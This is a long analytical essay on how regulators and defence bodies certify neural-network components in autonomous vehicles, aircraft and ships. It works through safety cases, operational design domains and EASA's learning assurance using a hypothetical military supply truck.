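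The manufacturer then has to write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the civilian truck, one claim might be that it stops before hitting anyone on a gravel road at 40 km/h. The argument would be that the detector reports a person at least 40 metres away and the brakes stop the truck within 20 metres. The evidence for the brakes would be a formula and a few test runs. The evidence for the detector would be scores on stored images, simulations and drives, and an assessor will ask how these show that the truck stops for anyone. The safety case makes it hard to hide a weak claim behind a large total of test miles, but writing it does not strengthen the evidence for the detector.

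Manufacturers gather this evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, because each compensates for a weakness of the others. In a simulation, engineers can run thousands of near-collisions safely, but the results are reliable only if the simulated cameras and pedestrians behave like real ones. On a track, engineers can repeat dangerous situations with real sensors, but they can cover only a few situations and must use dummies instead of people. Public roads provide the real mixture of events, but dangerous ones are rare. The regulations require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible and to understand the tools' limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests if they are not persuaded.

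The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose them, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The scenarios depend on the declared ODD and the safety case, and the assessor may consult the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims. This is the closest the road rules come to the withheld test set that the Pentagon requires, but it is less independent, because an assessor who works from the manufacturer's list of scenarios is unlikely to think of a case the manufacturer missed, such as the grey coat against the grey wall.

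#### The competent and careful driver

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires a system to perform at least at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard is hard to measure. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and the proposal does not presume that any one approach is best.

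One approach is to model a reference driver and ask which collisions that driver would avoid. The answer can depend on the reaction time assumed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8. By the stopping-distance formula, a driver who brakes after 0.7 seconds stops in about 22 metres and misses the pedestrian. One who takes 1.2 seconds needs 29 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. Both reaction times are defensible for a competent person. If the manufacturer chooses the slower driver, its system can hit this pedestrian and still meet the benchmark. The model also leaves out that a careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing a football roll into the road.

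Another approach is to compare crash rates with those of human drivers. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a manufacturer has to adjust them to represent a careful driver. The guidance proposal calls for appropriate selection and processing of such data. Crash rates are also averages, so they can hide a consistent failure, just as the missile's error rate could. A system that drives into one kind of road-works trailer every time might pass a comparison of total crash rates but would fail a scenario-by-scenario comparison that included the trailer.

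#### Why the drafters avoided fixed tests

In March 2026 Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The driving requirements are mostly qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The regulations set no numerical performance thresholds and prescribe no technology.

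The session report does not record the UN drafters' reasons. The European Union did give a reason for its own 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, automated driving systems are so complex that manufacturers have to supplement the tests with documentation showing that the systems are free from unreasonable risk. The UN drafters shifted the balance further toward documentation.

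There are other good reasons not to set a fixed test. One designed for a motorway lorry would be useless for a city taxi, since each has its own ODD. Developers can also train a network towards a published test, a risk the Pentagon avoids by withholding its test set. Crash tests have a milder form of this problem because a stronger door pillar helps in most side impacts, whereas a network that improves on ten staged crossings may not improve on an eleventh.

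Without thresholds, two competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval is valid in the other's country. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities applied to those that receive approvals from abroad. Britain answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Consistency therefore depends heavily on the guidance and interpretation document, which is meant to harmonise how authorities apply the rules. The drafters submitted it to the World Forum's November session.

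#### Cars driven by a single network

The regulations are neutral about technology, so they contain no separate requirements for a trained model. That neutrality is somewhat harder to maintain for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Testers can check the modular truck's detector and braking rule separately, but an end-to-end truck may have no detector to test.

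In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan described end-to-end systems as flexible and cheaper to deploy, partly because they depend less on detailed maps. It also raised concerns that they give limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is difficult to find. A later GlobalAutoRegs summary reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. Japan still wants to explore explainability further, and amendments remain possible. The drafting group has the subject on its agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

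I think the common view is right that a safety case can accommodate any kind of evidence, but too optimistic about the rest. When a conventional system fails, engineers find the faulty part, repair it and argue that the same failure will not recur. When a neural network fails and the cause is unknown, the manufacturer can only retrain it and test again, so the argument for the repair is no stronger than the tests.

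### Aircraft

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in writing rules specifically for learned components, and have been the most cautious about approving them. In conventional aircraft software, engineers break high-level requirements into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular lines of code. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that this method may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which replaces the missing trail from requirement to code with evidence about the data, the training and the finished model.

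Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, would turn this idea into detailed specifications. EASA wrote it partly in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An applicant would have to declare an operational domain and show that the system works safely and reliably within it. The applicant would also have to show that the training, validation and test data represent that domain and are independent of one another. The authority would check the evidence before approval, and demand more where the risk and the reliance on the AI are greater. In EASA's example, a tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it would if people rely on that output unchecked.

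An NPA is a non-binding draft for consultation. This one is also generic, so it does not connect the specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, airlines or air traffic control. EASA told Halldale's training magazine, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it plans to make that connection in a second proposal. That proposal is not in the list of recent work EASA prepared for a conference in September 2026. The list does include a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, which is guidance, not a rule.

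#### What the proposal leaves out

NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as unusual vibrations in engine records. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 has nearly the same scope. Despite their very different tasks, both organisations have thus concluded that they can so far write detailed procedures only for models trained on fixed collections of data.

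The proposal also covers only the lower of EASA's levels of AI. At level 1 the system assists a person. At level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, and EASA's roadmap divides this level according to whether a person can override the system. The supply truck would be at level 3 if it were an aircraft. So the most developed civil rules for learned components do not cover the systems that most need them. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for level 2 systems or for level 3 systems that a person can override, and that it expects the first approval in 2050 for systems that nobody can override.

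EASA also limits how safety-critical the first systems may be and does not permit models to learn in service. Developers train the model offline, freeze it, and release each new version through a controlled, documented change.

#### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It argues that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system. It also warns that a model at the limit of its ODD may stop responding or produce a made-up solution without alerting the crew.

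The warning about invented answers is well founded, because a pilot can work around a blank instrument much more easily than one that shows a wrong reading with no sign of a fault. The demand for understandable processing is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would exclude almost any large neural network, because a log of the calculation does not explain the result. EASA proposes a weaker standard that fits the level of explanation to the safety and operational context. For a runway detector, it might be enough to show the crew a box around the runway and a warning when visibility is outside the tested range.

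Explanations can also mislead. A network can put its box around the right runway because of a nearby car park, and the crew would see nothing wrong until they flew to an airport without one. I would therefore use explanations to help the crew notice errors, and rely on test data for evidence that errors are rare. The pilots have a stronger case when they oppose a lower standard of evidence for anything labelled AI, and EASA agrees that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

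#### The American approach and the industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent set of proposed specifications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within the existing certification system, starting with lower-risk uses and extending the methods as experience grows. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and the FAA expects to assure the two differently. The roadmap does not establish a means of compliance, so an applicant with a neural network in a safety-related function has to agree with the FAA, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

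Both agencies look to industry for a common method. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American partner, have been writing a joint process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It sets out how to develop and verify aviation products that contain machine-learning models, and its first issue concentrates on models trained offline. If the regulators recognise it, applicants could follow it instead of negotiating each step, as makers of conventional aircraft software already do with their own standard. It was still a draft in 2025, after several delays, so applicants should confirm that a final text exists before basing a certification plan on it.

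### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The code applies to cargo ships that steer themselves or that people operate from shore, and excludes warships.

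#### Envelope and fallback in the adopted text

The code separates the operational envelope from the ODD, which the road rules combine. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), which contains the adopted text, defines the operational envelope as "the description of the MASS's [maritime autonomous surface ship's] operational capabilities and limitations". The envelope applies to the whole ship, while each autonomous system on board has its own ODD, the range of conditions in which it is designed to operate as intended, including internal faults as well as weather and geography. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope.

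A hypothetical coastal freighter uses cameras to spot small boats. In heavy rain, the cameras are outside their ODD. If the ship can continue safely at lower speed with radar and a remote operator, it remains inside its envelope, in what the code calls a degraded state. If the radio link also fails, the ship may have to leave the envelope and enter a fallback state, perhaps by holding position away from the traffic lane. If its engine then stops and it cannot hold position, the crew or operators turn to a contingency plan, such as anchoring or calling a tug. A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

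This scheme is better than a single boundary around the vehicle because one component can fail without the whole voyage being treated as a failure, and because it gives testers specific transitions to try. The drafting is inconsistent once, in the chapter on system design, where "fallback state" appears in brackets after a phrase about continuing at reduced performance. The definitions would usually make that a degraded state. A submitter who used the looser meaning could count a slower ship as its fallback and never plan for the loss of the envelope. The road drafters have not yet settled their own version. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of open questions about the "mitigated risk condition" that a car enters after a fault or on leaving its ODD, including how to define it and what the car must do afterwards.

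Learned components make it difficult to meet the requirement that each system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. A wind gauge can check a limit on wind speed, but no instrument shows that an approaching fishing boat looks unlike every boat in the training images, and the vision system may assign its highest confidence to a wrong result. The ship would then never enter its fallback state, however well its designers had planned it.

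#### Approval by the flag state

The applicant submits a concept of operations, describing the ship and its operating envelope, to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Approval proceeds from a preliminary design through testing to a final decision, although the steps can overlap. The benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship, and the applicant and the flag state agree on how to assess it. Remote operators should help validate the system in realistic situations, much as soldiers do in operational testing.

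A ship can start work before its full-scale trials if its separate systems have passed their tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. It then receives a provisional certificate limited to a specified period and area. The operating envelope starts small and grows with the evidence, as in the early flights of a new aircraft. Certificates lapse when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is satisfied that the ship complies. A second authority therefore looks at the evidence, a step that the 1958 agreement on vehicles does not require.

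The code's chapters on design, approval and software never mention machine learning. Under the code, software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. This wording is stricter than EASA's, but the code gives no method for judging whether a neural network meets it, and the software standards it refers to are mostly for conventional programs. A flag state that receives a learned collision-avoidance system therefore has to find its own test for explainability or accept a description of how the developers trained the model.

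People must also be able to take over. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal commentary on a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) finds this requirement hard to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous function as one that needs no human intervention. The two are compatible in principle, since a function can run alone while somebody retains the power to stop it. But her doubt is reasonable in practice, because the code calls for "ample time" and sufficient information for the person taking over, and a learned system that fails without detecting the failure provides neither.

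### Civil and defence rules compared

In all three civil regimes, the applicant proposes the envelope, and the benchmark is existing practice: a careful driver, the current safety of aviation or a conventional ship. The regulators set no general limit on how often a learned component may be wrong, and the Pentagon's directive likewise leaves "acceptable levels" of failure undefined. Civil approvers differ from military ones in that an aviation authority or a flag state does not need the machine for its own operations, while the officials who approve an autonomous weapon belong to the department that wants to use it. American road vehicles are the exception, because the manufacturer certifies its own product.

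The largest difference is that civil regulators do not assume an enemy who studies the system and adapts. They do consider some malicious acts, since the ships code covers cyberattacks and unauthorised access, and EASA lists cyber threats among the matters to monitor. But an opponent who changes what a ship's cameras see without breaking into its computer is a different problem from a hacker.

The difference affects what a test result means. Let $p_i$ be the share of encounters that happen in condition $i$, and $f_i$ the system's failure rate in that condition. Its overall failure rate is

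$$F = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

Suppose a detector fails once in 10,000 encounters in ordinary conditions, but once in five when a person is carrying a large mirror. If mirrors occur in one encounter in 100,000, they barely affect the overall failure rate $F$, which is about 0.0001. A civil regulator can reasonably accept the detector on that basis, because the number of people carrying mirrors does not depend on the detector's weakness. Civil testers therefore need good estimates of how often each condition occurs. An enemy who discovers the weakness will hand out mirrors, and $F$ will rise towards 0.2, so military testers have to find the worst condition an enemy could arrange.

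Civil operating conditions can also change after approval. Pedestrians may learn that automated cars always yield, and step out more often. Merchant ships sometimes sail into wars. At the same session where it adopted the ships code, the IMO committee passed a resolution on attacks in and around the Strait of Hormuz, which recorded that 38 merchant ships had been attacked. Still, when civil regulators approve a system, they expect conditions to mostly stay as the testers found them. An army that bought the civilian truck because it was approved would have to test it again with someone trying to fool the detector.

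## Writing down the envelope

Defence and civil rules both call for a declared envelope, but they leave most of its contents to the system's builders. The builders first list the conditions that could matter, from the road surface to enemy jamming. They give each condition a range in measurable units and rule out combinations that are unsafe even when each condition is acceptable on its own. Finally, they state how the system will detect that it is leaving the envelope and what it will do in response. For the supply truck, all this fits on a page, but it is much harder to work out from that page which images the truck's obstacle detector has to handle.

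### A standard list of conditions

Road engineers can start from ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard that lists operating conditions for automated vehicles in three groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio links. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), is a British specification that used the same groups earlier and informed the ISO standard. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503.

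The list is a hierarchy, so including a broad heading includes everything under it. Under the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, if a developer includes roundabouts without qualification, the system must also handle double and mini roundabouts.

Many of the headings have numerical limits. Light rain is less than 2.5 mm an hour, daytime is more than 2,000 lux, and night is less than 1 lux. But rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a rain limit also needs a stated averaging time and area. A gauge at the depot may record light rain while the truck drives through a cloudburst. Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see, and warns that "visibility" applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog has a physical measure, the distance over which a beam of light fades to 5 percent of its strength.

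Numbers can also be wrong. One example in PAS 1883 allows curves with a radius of curvature below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. The writer presumably meant a radius of at least 500 metres. Checking each limit against one concrete case would catch most such errors.

Some limits depend on one another. In another of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one line per condition cannot express this dependence, so PAS 1883 also gives a version written in sentences, with an exception that bars the vehicle from motorways when it rains. ISO's format has conditional statements as well as inclusions and exclusions.

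ISO also separates the ODD, the conditions a vehicle can handle, from the target operational domain, the place where someone wants to use it. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain, so the vehicle needs an objective boundary and a fallback for when it crosses that boundary.

### The truck's envelope

The table applies this procedure to the truck, using invented figures. ISO's list has no heading for an enemy, so the last row adds one.

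| Condition | Inside the envelope | How the truck notices the limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Surveyed route of gravel or packed earth, slopes up to 10% | Satellite position, stored map, tilt sensor | Stop and alert the depot |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h, or 20 km/h if visibility is below 100 m | Wheel sensors | Brake to the limit |
| Light | At least 2,000 lux | Light sensor | Park at the next waiting point |
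| Rain | Up to 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the truck | Rain sensor | Park at the next waiting point |
| Dust and fog | Visibility of at least 30 m | Optical sensor beside the camera | Stop with warning lights on |
| People, animals, vehicles | Any posture or load, up to ten people within 50 m | No independent sensor | Depot closes the route if it expects a crowd |
| Communications | Gaps of up to 30 seconds | Timer on the radio link | Park at the next waiting point |
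| Threats | Jamming of satellite signals up to a stated strength at the antenna | Satellite receiver | Drive to the nearest guarded point by map and wheel sensors |

The speed rule follows from the braking formula. With a delay of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the truck stops in about 18 metres from 40 km/h and in 6 metres from 20 km/h. Beneath the table, the engineers add the forbidden combinations of conditions, which might include driving towards a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon when visibility is below 100 metres. The truck can check this rule because it can calculate the sun's position from its clock and location.

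The row for people has a common fault. Only the detector can count people, so if it misses eight out of ten, the truck registers two and keeps driving. A limit that the system cannot measure independently has to become a rule for humans, such as closing the route on market day.

### From the aircraft's conditions to the network's

A table for the whole truck is too coarse for choosing training images. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning recognises this problem in aviation and, like the ships code, asks for two descriptions. The operational domain covers the whole system. The ODD covers only the learned component, in enough detail for engineers to select, collect and prepare its data. (Road engineers usually apply "ODD" to the whole vehicle, so it is worth checking which meaning a document uses.)

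EASA does not prescribe a way of getting from one description to the other. Werner proposed one in a master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025). Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed it further in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

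The test case is PYCASX, an open-source program that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. The system that inspired it looks up advice in a table that is hard to fit on current certified avionics, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the table.

The engineers begin with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and in what situations, including some beyond its limits. From this they write a table of operating limits for the whole system. For example, the table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet a minute, and excludes adverse weather. They then divide the system into functions and mark those that a network performs. In PYCASX, conventional equipment locates the aircraft and alerts the pilots. The networks only choose the advice, with one network for vertical manoeuvres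 and another for horizontal ones.

Next, the engineers work out what each condition in the system's table means for each network. For the vertical network, they replace absolute altitude with relative altitude, up to 10,000 feet either way, because the difference in height between the two aircraft is what matters. That figure follows from the system's table. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet a minute while the other descends at the same rate, their relative altitude changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the network's ODD. The horizontal network's greatest distance, 122,000 feet, matches two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each for a minute. If someone later raises a speed limit in the system's table, the engineers can identify which training data no longer cover a wide enough range.

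The networks' tables have two extra columns. One names the sensor that supplies each value. The other records how often each value occurs (the distribution), but Werner and colleagues leave it mostly blank until someone has collected the data. That order is risky because a distribution copied from the data can't be used to check whether the data are representative. It would be safer to write down an expected distribution first, from traffic records or a survey of the route, and compare the data with it.

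Some entries in the ODD are assumptions that will not hold in operation. For example, it sets the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, in line with earlier research. Read strictly, this excludes every flight with a human pilot. During a five-second delay, the two aircraft in the vertical example would change their relative altitude by more than 800 feet. Because the table lists reaction time, a reviewer can object to the value. Unlisted conditions are more dangerous, because readers of such a table assume they have no effect on the system.

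Werner and colleagues compare their horizontal network's ODD, which has 16 attributes, with one that the MLEAP research consortium wrote for a similar system. MLEAP's version has six attributes and gives no units. It also doesn't restrict the other aircraft to aeroplanes, so a dataset that complies with it could include helicopters. The missing units cause trouble even in this comparison, where Werner and colleagues describe MLEAP's speeds, which go up to 1,200, as feet per minute. The top speed would then be about 12 knots, which is too slow for an aeroplane. Feet per second would give a plausible 711 knots.

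The method makes it easy to trace a data requirement back to an operation, but PYCASX is an undemanding test of it. The networks' inputs are already numbers such as relative altitude, so the rows of the table nearly match what the networks receive. They would not match so closely if the input were a camera image.

### What the detector's data must contain

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a similar method for a detector that works on images. Experts wrote operational scenarios, partly in ISO 34503's terms, and the engineers refined the resulting conditions for the detector. For the truck, the detector's conditions exclude communications and satellite jamming because they don't change the image. The conditions still include people, but their size in pixels matters more than their height in metres.

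Suppose the detector has to report a person 40 metres away, and each pixel of its camera covers 0.03 degrees. A standing adult 1.7 metres tall is then about 81 pixels high, while someone lying across the road, 0.3 metres high, is only about 14. If the detector cannot reliably find people that small, the engineers have to change the truck's own table. At 20 km/h, with the same margin for braking, the detector needs to report the person from only 13 metres, where they are about 44 pixels high. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) likewise sends restrictions found at component level back to the system's designers for negotiation.

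In the camera image, the light row translates to the sun's position, glare and shadow, and dust translates to a loss of contrast. The truck also adds mud on the lens and blur from vibration, neither of which has a row in the original table.

A first plan for the data might combine four postures, four distance bands, three levels of dust, three positions of the sun, two road surfaces, and dry or wet ground. That makes 576 combinations before the engineers remove the forbidden ones. At 50 images per combination, they need 28,800 images, not counting any of goats. The training and test data should both cover these combinations but come from different drives, since neighbouring frames from one drive are almost identical. The engineers should therefore record the drive and date of every image as well as its conditions. The test data also need scenes just outside the limits, such as visibility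 of 25 metres, to check whether the truck enters its fallback.

Each combination should refer to a row of the truck's table, and each row to a part of the supply run. For example, the plan needs images of people lying down because the row for people allows any posture. That row allows any posture because mechanics sometimes work under broken-down vehicles on this road. If the army moves the repairs elsewhere, that alone doesn't justify deleting the images, since an injured person may also lie in the road.

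### When the same words cover different images

People write an envelope in categories such as "light rain" and "packed earth", but a network responds to pixel patterns that nobody chose or listed. A man carrying a mattress on his head at noon meets every condition in the truck's table, but he may still be outside the training distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that system-level limits do not always match the limits of the data. The detector can also miss an ordinary pedestrian who resembles many in its training images.

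Let $z$ be an image and $g(z)$ the conditions in which the camera took it, as the rows of the table describe them. If $E$ is the written envelope, the detector has to cope with every image in the set

$$g^{-1}(E) = \{z : g(z) \in E\}$$

A test under given conditions is good evidence about other images with the same $g(z)$ only if the detector's output depends mainly on those conditions and not on the rest of the image. The brakes nearly meet this requirement, but the detector does not. For a runway detector, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* first defines the image-level ODD as the infinite set of images a camera could capture during landing, and describes this definition as unexploitable.

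Adding rows helps with each gap that someone notices. After a near miss with a grey coat against a grey wall, the engineers could add a minimum contrast between a person and the background. They can measure that contrast in stored images, where a label marks the person, and deliberately test low-contrast cases. But the truck cannot enforce the limit on the road, because it would have to find the person before it could measure the contrast. The list also has no natural end. Dario and colleagues observe that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain fully.

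Another approach is to derive the ODD from the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts often leave an ODD incomplete and find the links between conditions almost impossible to define in advance. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded combination of conditions. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the height at $x$ of the bump around record $i$, the overall membership of $x$ in the ODD is

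$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and $x$ is inside if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the truck's engineers scale dust and lowness of the sun from 0 to 1, and have only two records, one of heavy dust at noon and one of clear air with a low sun. A table of ranges would include heavy dust with a low sun, since each value is within its range. With Gaussian bumps of width 0.3, the membership of that combination is only about 0.008, so any reasonable threshold excludes it.

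Deriving the envelope from data reveals missing combinations that a table doesn't show, but only among conditions that somebody recorded, so it still misses the grey coat. It also describes the places where the data was collected, which may not be where the truck has to go. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from data, and worked from the system downwards. The two approaches are most useful together, because engineers can find combinations that the written envelope includes but the data-derived one excludes, then either collect more images of them or forbid them.

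*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for an architecture that forwards only inputs that are both inside the ODD and in distribution. For images, checking that an input is in distribution requires a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which can itself make mistakes.

### Too broad or too narrow

The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A rule against touching any object would prevent the arm from grasping the tool, while a rule against touching only listed objects means it may hit anything missing from the list. Removing such requirements because nobody can test them leaves designers with only a vague goal. The guidebook recommends requiring the minimum capability the mission needs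 and recording the assumptions behind it.

An envelope that covers "all weather" has the same weakness as the vague goal. Testers cannot cover it, and a single failure in a snowstorm refutes it. Narrowing each row makes testing easier but costs availability. If seven conditions each hold 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, they all hold together only

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

of the time, so the truck stands idle for 30 percent of the hours when the camp might need it. In reality, rain, poor light and bad visibility tend to come together, which reduces the loss. A supply officer can still use the calculation to decide which limit is worth the cost of relaxing. If the camp can wait a day for fuel, the engineers might keep all seven.

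### Missions that drift

Armed forces often use equipment for jobs its designers did not intend. American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings. This worked because people devised new techniques and carried them out. The Department of Defense expects the uses of autonomous systems to change too, and gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and then has to work where an enemy blocks the signal. When no operator is continuously in control, testers have to establish whether the system can do the new job.

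Some drift crosses a written limit. If the camp asks for night deliveries, anyone who checks the request against the light row can see the conflict. But drift can also stay within every written limit. If a market opens beside the supply road, the road is still gravel, the truck still runs in daylight, and there are rarely more than ten people near it at once. However, the truck now passes 30 people on each run instead of one, and many of them carry goods that hide their outline.

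The envelope should therefore state the mission as well as the conditions: what the truck carries, where, in which seasons, and who else uses the road. It should also include the expected frequencies, so that the unit can compare them with what the truck meets. People should count the pedestrians in a sample of stored images, since the detector's own count would omit everyone it missed. When the mission changes, the engineers can rewrite the target operational domain, compare it with the ODD row by row, and limit new tests to the differences. This matters because the department also warns that excessive retesting can delay a capability troops need.

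### Conditions an enemy chooses

As with the mirrors, an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it as often as possible. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the enemy and $f(x,a)$ the failure rate in condition $x$ when the enemy takes action $a$. The rate that matters is then

$$\max_{a \in A} f(x,a)$$

An envelope can state this kind of claim if its writers can describe $A$ in terms that testers can use, as they can for simple jamming. In open terrain, the strength of a jamming signal falls with the square of distance, so a 10-watt jammer one kilometre away has the same effect as a similar 40-watt jammer at two kilometres. The envelope can therefore limit signal strength at the truck's antenna instead of listing individual jammers, and testers can reproduce that strength. False satellite signals need a separate row because they can mislead a receiver without overpowering it.

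For the detector, the set might be "anything a person can wear or place on the road". That description gives testers no quantity to measure and no way to know when they have tried enough. The envelope's writers can narrow the set by assuming that the enemy has only local materials, has watched no more than five runs, and has no copy of the network. Because the truck cannot sense when one of these assumptions fails, they belong in the envelope only with a date and the name of an intelligence officer responsible for reviewing them.

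An enemy can also exploit the boundary. Because the truck stops when visibility falls below 30 metres, an enemy can use a smoke grenade to stop it at an ambush. If it drove on through the smoke, though, it might run over someone. The safest fallback in peacetime may be the worst on a contested road, so the envelope needs a separate fallback for each situation, and a commander has to choose between them before the truck leaves the depot.

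## What can be settled before training and what must wait for the trained model

Once the engineers have written the envelope and the data plan, they can train the truck's obstacle detector. They may already have a long file of requirements, data sources, labelling rules and pass marks, but it doesn't describe the network, which doesn't exist yet.

People who say that nobody knows a learned component's behaviour before training may mean that no requirement corresponds to particular parameters, so engineers have to run the detector to find out whether it reports a person lying in the road. The requirement is also awkward to write, because it has to allow for some misses. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA commentary on EASA's first draft, Brat notes that NASA's tool for writing requirements in formal logic would need an extension to handle probabilities. Brat also lists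 what characterises a machine-learning failure among the questions NASA has not studied.

People may instead mean that two training runs on the same data produce different networks, which Manual 5000.101 also recognises. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Engineers who reuse a seed on the same hardware and software can often reproduce the same network, but nothing about the supply road makes one seed better than another.

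Or they may mean that good performance on familiar inputs does not determine behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Two detectors can give the same output on every image the engineers collected and different outputs on the first image of an overturned cart. Once the engineers freeze one network, they can test it against each requirement without considering how other training runs would have turned out, but they still won't know how it responds to an overturned cart until someone tests it on one.

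### The W-shaped process

Conventional aviation development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. For learning assurance, EASA's concept paper turns the V into a W, because engineers have to verify the trained model and then the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

Before training, the engineers first set requirements for the system's performance, how it will detect out-of-distribution inputs and what data it will record in service. They also specify the origin of the training, validation and test data, the quality of the labels and the independence of the three sets. They then collect the data and check it for completeness, for example by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. The truck's 576 combinations of posture, distance, dust and other factors are cells of this kind. EASA accepts that judging completeness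 usually takes extensive expert work, and that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

The learning plan comes next. It specifies the model type, the learning algorithm and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. It also sets acceptable levels for the finished model, although EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant. For the truck, the plan might require the detector's distance estimate to change by less than a metre when vibration blurs the image by two pixels. Engineers who set such a limit after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the network already meets.

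Each item in the plan has a counterpart that waits for the trained model:

| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Expected scores on each dataset | Measured score on the test set |
| Generalisation | Calculated bound on the gap between training error and operational error | Check of that bound on test data |
| Repeatability of training | Plan for setting the initial parameters | Effect of changing the data, labels or random start |
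| Stability of the model | Size of disturbance and acceptable change in output | Response to sensor noise across the whole ODD |
| Robustness | Measures and acceptable levels | Results on edge cases, out-of-distribution inputs and deliberate attacks |

The bound on generalisation looks like an exception, because engineers can calculate it without a trained model. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on $N$ training examples and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error in operation, one classical bound in EASA's paper is

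$$|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest, the engineers would need about 3.5 billion images to bring the bound down to five percentage points. Their plan has 28,800.

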